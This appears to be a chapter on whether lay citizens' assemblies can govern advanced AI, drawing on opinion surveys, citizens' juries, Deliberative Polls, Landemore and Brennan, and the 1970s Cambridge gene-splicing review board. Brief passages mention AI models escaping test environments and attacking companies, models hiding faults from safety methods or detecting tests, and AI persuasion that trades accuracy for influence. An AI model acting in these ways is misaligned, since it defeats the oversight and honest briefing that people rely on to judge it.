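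This result calls for some caution. The option that came first was "independent subject matter experts, including those from groups representing the public interest", which could attract people who wanted a consumer group in charge as well as people who wanted a computer scientist. Fathom campaigns for independent organisations to verify AI systems, so it has an interest in the answer. Slightly more of its respondents were excited about AI than concerned, whereas all five of Roser's surveys found more concern than excitement.

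Other surveys, however, had similar results. Gallup found that 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release. Opinion was more divided on who should write the rules. People could choose both the government and companies working together, and 54% chose the former and 53% the latter. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, asked who should determine how advanced AI develops, international scientific organisations, government regulators and independent scientific organisations all ranked above AI companies.

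These answers weaken the case for giving the companies' own experts the final say, especially as only 24% of people in the Quinnipiac poll had even some trust in the leaders of AI companies. They also weaken the case for citizens' assemblies. In Fathom's newer survey, *AI Governance*, people supported community input into AI decisions in principle but ranked it well below accountability and safety standards. Much of the public apparently wants experts to make these judgements, provided they don't work for the companies they are judging.

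A voter can hold that view without understanding safety tests, but when experts disagree about the danger, someone still has to decide which of them to trust.

### What people conclude after hearing evidence

In 2019, two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members, spent five days considering how far people should rely on AI systems that can't explain their decisions. Van der Veer and colleagues describe the results in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). The jurors compared three imaginary systems, where the more accurate ones gave less explanation. They considered using these systems to diagnose strokes, match kidneys to patients, select job applicants and deal with offenders.

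Jurors preferred accuracy for the two medical uses. For the other two, they valued explanations at least as much, partly because rejected applicants can learn from them and they help people find bias. Professionals often assume that patients want explanations more than these jurors did. The jurors clearly understood the choice and weighed it differently for different uses. But the organisers told them how accurate each system was, and the most important dispute about superintelligence is over whether anyone can know how accurate such a system is.

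Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has worked with much larger groups. In a Deliberative Poll, researchers survey a representative sample, give it balanced briefing papers, let people discuss the subject in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. In October 2023, the lab and Meta ran one with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In the final survey, majorities accepted chatbots that behave like humans or remember past conversations, as long as users know they do.

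Meta could use those answers to design a product. It did not ask participants whether it should build more powerful models at all. Rose (2026) writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* that the project has since grown into a consortium of several companies. Rose, who worked on it at Meta and is now at IBM, also points to newer public bodies on AI, including the Snohomish Civic Assembly and the Utah Common Ground Panels.

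Deliberation can change minds a great deal. At a Deliberative Poll on American politics in 2019, 526 voters spent a long weekend in Texas. Republican support for requiring undocumented immigrants to leave the country before applying to live there fell from 79% to 40%, and Democratic support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. Each party retreated from a policy it had favoured, so the change was not simply a matter of one party winning over the other.

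A change of mind isn't necessarily an improvement, though. Rose argues that giving the public a regular role produces better policy. He cites figures from Audrey Tang showing that Taiwanese citizens' trust in their government rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020, after the government introduced new ways of consulting them. Even if the consultations caused the whole rise, that wouldn't show that policy improved, because people can trust a government that makes mistakes.

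The Forecasting Research Institute came closer to testing how people judge catastrophic risk. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), it brought together 11 people worried about AI, mostly specialists, and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks reading and debating each other's arguments. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

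The sceptics had more practice at weighing evidence than almost any group chosen by lot, and their estimate of the risk still ended up more than a hundred times lower than the specialists'. Nobody knows which group was right. Benjamin Todd found that superforecasters have since underestimated AI's progress by more than AI experts did, which is some reason to think that skilled outsiders tend to expect too little of AI. An assembly that heard from both groups probably wouldn't settle on a reliable figure either, but it could still decide what to do when informed people's estimates range from 0.12% to 20%, as governments already have to.

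### Landemore and Brennan on what makes a group competent

Hélène Landemore, the political theorist behind the proposed global assembly, argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that a varied group can make better decisions than a group of its cleverest members. Clever people with similar training tend to get stuck in the same places. Someone with a different background may see a way forward, which the others can then improve.

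The argument draws on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. In their model, problem-solvers take turns improving a solution until nobody can improve it further. A random group drawn from a large pool beats a group made up of the best individuals under these conditions:

- The problem is too hard for any one person to solve reliably.
- Everyone has some ability, so that each person gets stuck in only a limited number of places.
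- Whenever the group is stuck short of the best solution, at least one person in the pool can improve on it.
- Everyone can recognise a better solution when they see it.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem has little mathematical content and can't support the claims people make for it. Its assumptions rule out much of what could go wrong. The last condition is the hardest to meet in AI alignment, because a method that makes a model safer can look exactly like one that teaches it to hide its faults. If a varied group can't tell them apart, it could keep making its answer worse while believing it was improving it. The condition is easier to meet when the question is whether a shutdown procedure would work at three in the morning, which a night-shift nurse might judge better than a programmer.

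Landemore also uses a result about averages. If several people guess a number, the squared error of their average guess equals their average squared error minus the spread of their guesses around that average:

(*c* − *t*)² = average of (*g* − *t*)² − average of (*g* − *c*)²,

where *t* is the true value, *g* is each person's guess and *c* is the average guess. Suppose that a model will be able to break into a certain network in 12 months, and three groups try to predict when.

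| Group | Guesses in months | Average squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar specialists | 15, 16, 17 | 16.7 | 0.7 | 16 |
| Varied lay people | 4, 12, 23 | 61.7 | 60.7 | 1 |
| Lay people with a shared bias | 20, 24, 28 | 154.7 | 10.7 | 144 |

The varied lay people are individually less accurate than the specialists but more accurate as a group, because their errors nearly cancel out. The lay people in the bottom row all guess too late, so averaging helps them very little. Todd's comparison of forecasts suggests that the real public is more like the bottom row, at least on the speed of AI progress, which it underestimated by more than the experts did.

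The philosopher Jason Brennan thinks such shared errors are normal. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he argues that most voters know very little about politics because they have no reason to learn. One vote almost never decides an election, so a person who spends a month studying AI policy gets the same government as a neighbour who doesn't. The neighbour can also hold a comforting but mistaken belief without being worse off for it.

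Whether voting corrects these errors depends on how likely each voter is to be right. If 101 people vote independently on whether a system is safe, and each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority is right about 84% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, the majority is right only about 16% of the time. Adding voters makes the first group more accurate and the second less accurate.

Brennan compares an ignorant electorate to a jury that convicts someone without listening to the evidence. The defendant could fairly complain even if the verdict was correct. Brennan thinks people have a similar right not to have incompetent groups make high-stakes political decisions for them, and so suggests giving more political power to people who know more. That helps only if someone can identify those people fairly. A test of knowledge about AI would be easy to abuse, since whoever wrote the questions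 could exclude people they disagreed with. Many employees of AI companies would also probably pass.

His argument applies much more strongly to a referendum than to an assembly. A member of a 100-person assembly has a real chance of affecting the result, and the organisers can pay members to spend weeks studying the question. Brennan discusses a scheme, proposed by Claudio López-Guerra, that would pick voters by lot and require them to learn about the issues before voting, which is fairly close to the bodies Landemore favours. The two have debated each other at book length and still disagree about whether ordinary people can usually be trusted to rule. But both could object to putting a decision about AI to people who had heard no evidence.

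### Asilomar and the Cambridge review board

The best-known case of lay people judging a frightening new technology began with worries among the scientists developing it. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other biologists asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped and spread, and Berg put off the experiment. In July 1974, he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on the kinds of gene splicing that worried the group most, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics.

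#### What the scientists decided

About 140 scientists met at Asilomar for four days in February 1975. A few lawyers and 16 journalists also attended, but no members of the public took part in the decisions. The scientists agreed to match the precautions to the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory hygiene, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The scientists also agreed to postpone the most dangerous experiments.

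The organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda, which made agreement easier. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned the recommendations into rules. The rules applied only to federally funded work, so private companies could ignore them.

#### What the residents decided

That same summer, Harvard was planning a laboratory for moderately risky experiments. Some of its biologists objected, and the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, held two crowded public hearings where the scientists argued with each other. The city council then asked Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to pause the riskier work for three months, and later extended the pause. Both universities complied.

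The city manager appointed eight residents to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board rather than choosing them by lot, and he left out anyone who did this kind of research. A former mayor who ran a heating-oil business chaired the board. Besides the nurse, the nun and the engineer, its members included a doctor, a community activist, a former city councillor and Sheldon Krimsky, a philosopher who studied science policy. They were much better educated than a random group of residents would have been.

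The board met about twice a week from late summer and spent roughly 100 hours on the question. It heard scientists on both sides, visited laboratories and staged a kind of trial in which opposing experts questioned each other. The members had to learn enough biology to notice when an expert was avoiding a question, though nobody expected them to learn enough to run an experiment.

In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under the federal rules, provided that laboratories also checked their bacteria for contamination and antibiotic resistance and monitored their workers' health. The council made the recommendations law in February. The law banned the most dangerous class of experiment and set up a permanent city committee to oversee the rest. It also covered private companies, whose exemption was the largest gap in the federal rules.

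The board wrote that such decisions "must not be adjudicated within the inner circles of the scientific establishment", though it had mostly accepted what the establishment proposed.

#### How it turned out

Researchers around the world have since done an enormous number of gene-splicing experiments. In 2008, Berg knew of none that had harmed public health. In the late 1970s, scientists also tested the fear directly by exposing mice to bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse virus, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed its rules over the following years. Biotechnology companies moved to Cambridge, which is now one of the industry's main centres.

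This safety record is weak evidence of how good the board's judgement was. If the research was never very dangerous, approving everything would have worked just as well, while a ban would have needlessly delayed useful medicine by years. The way the board worked is better evidence. After four months of listening to experts who disagreed, eight people with other jobs rejected both a ban and unrestricted research, and extended the rules to companies that the scientists' scheme hadn't covered.

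### How AI differs

A pause was much easier to arrange for gene splicing than for AI. Fairly few laboratories did the research, many of them depended on government grants, and the scientists who asked for the pause were among the leaders in the field. They mainly risked losing a discovery to a rival, while a frontier AI developer has far more at stake.

The source of the danger was also local. An epidemic could have spread far beyond Cambridge, but it would have started in a building the city could inspect. Nobody at Hugging Face could have inspected the training of the OpenAI models that attacked it, or voted on the safety rules for that training. A city that banned frontier training today would do little to protect its residents, because models trained elsewhere could still harm them.

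AI models have already escaped from their test environments and attacked real companies, so members of an AI assembly would have actual incidents to examine. The Cambridge board had none, because the feared harm never appeared there. But biologists could learn how dangerous the bacteria were by infecting a few mice under controlled conditions. If the argument about critical tries is right, no equally safe experiment can show what a misaligned AI would do once it could take over.

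The Cambridge council could also have reversed its decision and stopped the research the following week if laboratory workers had begun to fall ill. An assembly that wrongly approved a superintelligence might not be able to do the same. The Cambridge case is therefore good evidence that lay people can write sensible rules for an uncertain technology while failures are still survivable, but much weaker evidence that they would recognise the first failure that was not survivable.

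### Persuasion by AI

An assembly judging AI would face a difficulty that no one had in 1976, because AI could argue its own case. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI beat champion debaters at changing people's minds and was about three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

The AI had an advantage because it could produce a lot of information very quickly. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and length, coached experts did as well as it did. This suggests that an assembly could protect itself by making every side present its case in person, for the same length of time.

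Large amounts of information are also hard to check. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), tested chatbots on nearly 77,000 people. The techniques that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A member who asked a chatbot to explain a safety report might come away more confident and worse informed.

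Hidden persuasion seems to be a smaller danger. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes a study of 3,160 people in which a chatbot secretly argued against their views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

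A one-point shift could still decide a close referendum if a widely used chatbot nudged all its users the same way. The study also concerned a familiar kind of policy, on which people already had views. Members of an AI assembly might have weaker opinions about, for example, how to monitor a training run, and weaker opinions are probably easier to change. Even so, organisers should worry most about whoever openly explains the subject to the members.

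### Who briefs the members

An assembly would get almost all its information about an unreleased model from a few witnesses, and many of the best informed would work for the company that made it. A briefing could mislead people without containing any false statements. For example, a company might truthfully report that a model had passed 99 of 100 safety tests but leave out that the model could detect when someone was testing it.

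Deliberative Polls partly address this problem by asking people on opposing sides to review the briefing papers before participants read them. For AI, the reviewers would have to include both people who think the risk is negligible and people who want all frontier development to stop. Their review wouldn't help if the companies withheld important evidence, so the assembly would also need its own technical staff and the legal right to evidence that outside evaluators now lack.

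Members should be able to call witnesses themselves, because a briefing that looks balanced can still leave out the most important question. The mock trial in Cambridge was similarly useful, because someone who can't tell which of two experts is right may still notice that one has no answer to the other's objection. This method favours good debaters, so members would also need the arguments in writing, with time to check them.

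Organisers would have to protect the members as well as the evidence. A company with billions of dollars at stake could easily find the 100 members and show them advertisements or offer them jobs. Courts protect jurors by restricting contact with them, and an assembly could keep its members' names private until it had voted. It could also give members an AI system to help with reading. Preferably, the system would come from a developer with no stake in the decision, and every answer would be recorded so that the other members could inspect it.

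A government could check an assembly's verdict by running two assemblies at once with different organisers and briefing teams. If both heard all the main arguments and reached opposite conclusions, the government would know that the verdict depended on more than the evidence. Some differences would be due to chance, however. Suppose that, after hearing the evidence, 45% of the population would favour lifting a pause on frontier AI and 55% would oppose it. A random assembly of 100 would still produce a majority for lifting it about one time in seven. If lifting the pause required 60 votes, that would happen only about one time in 500.
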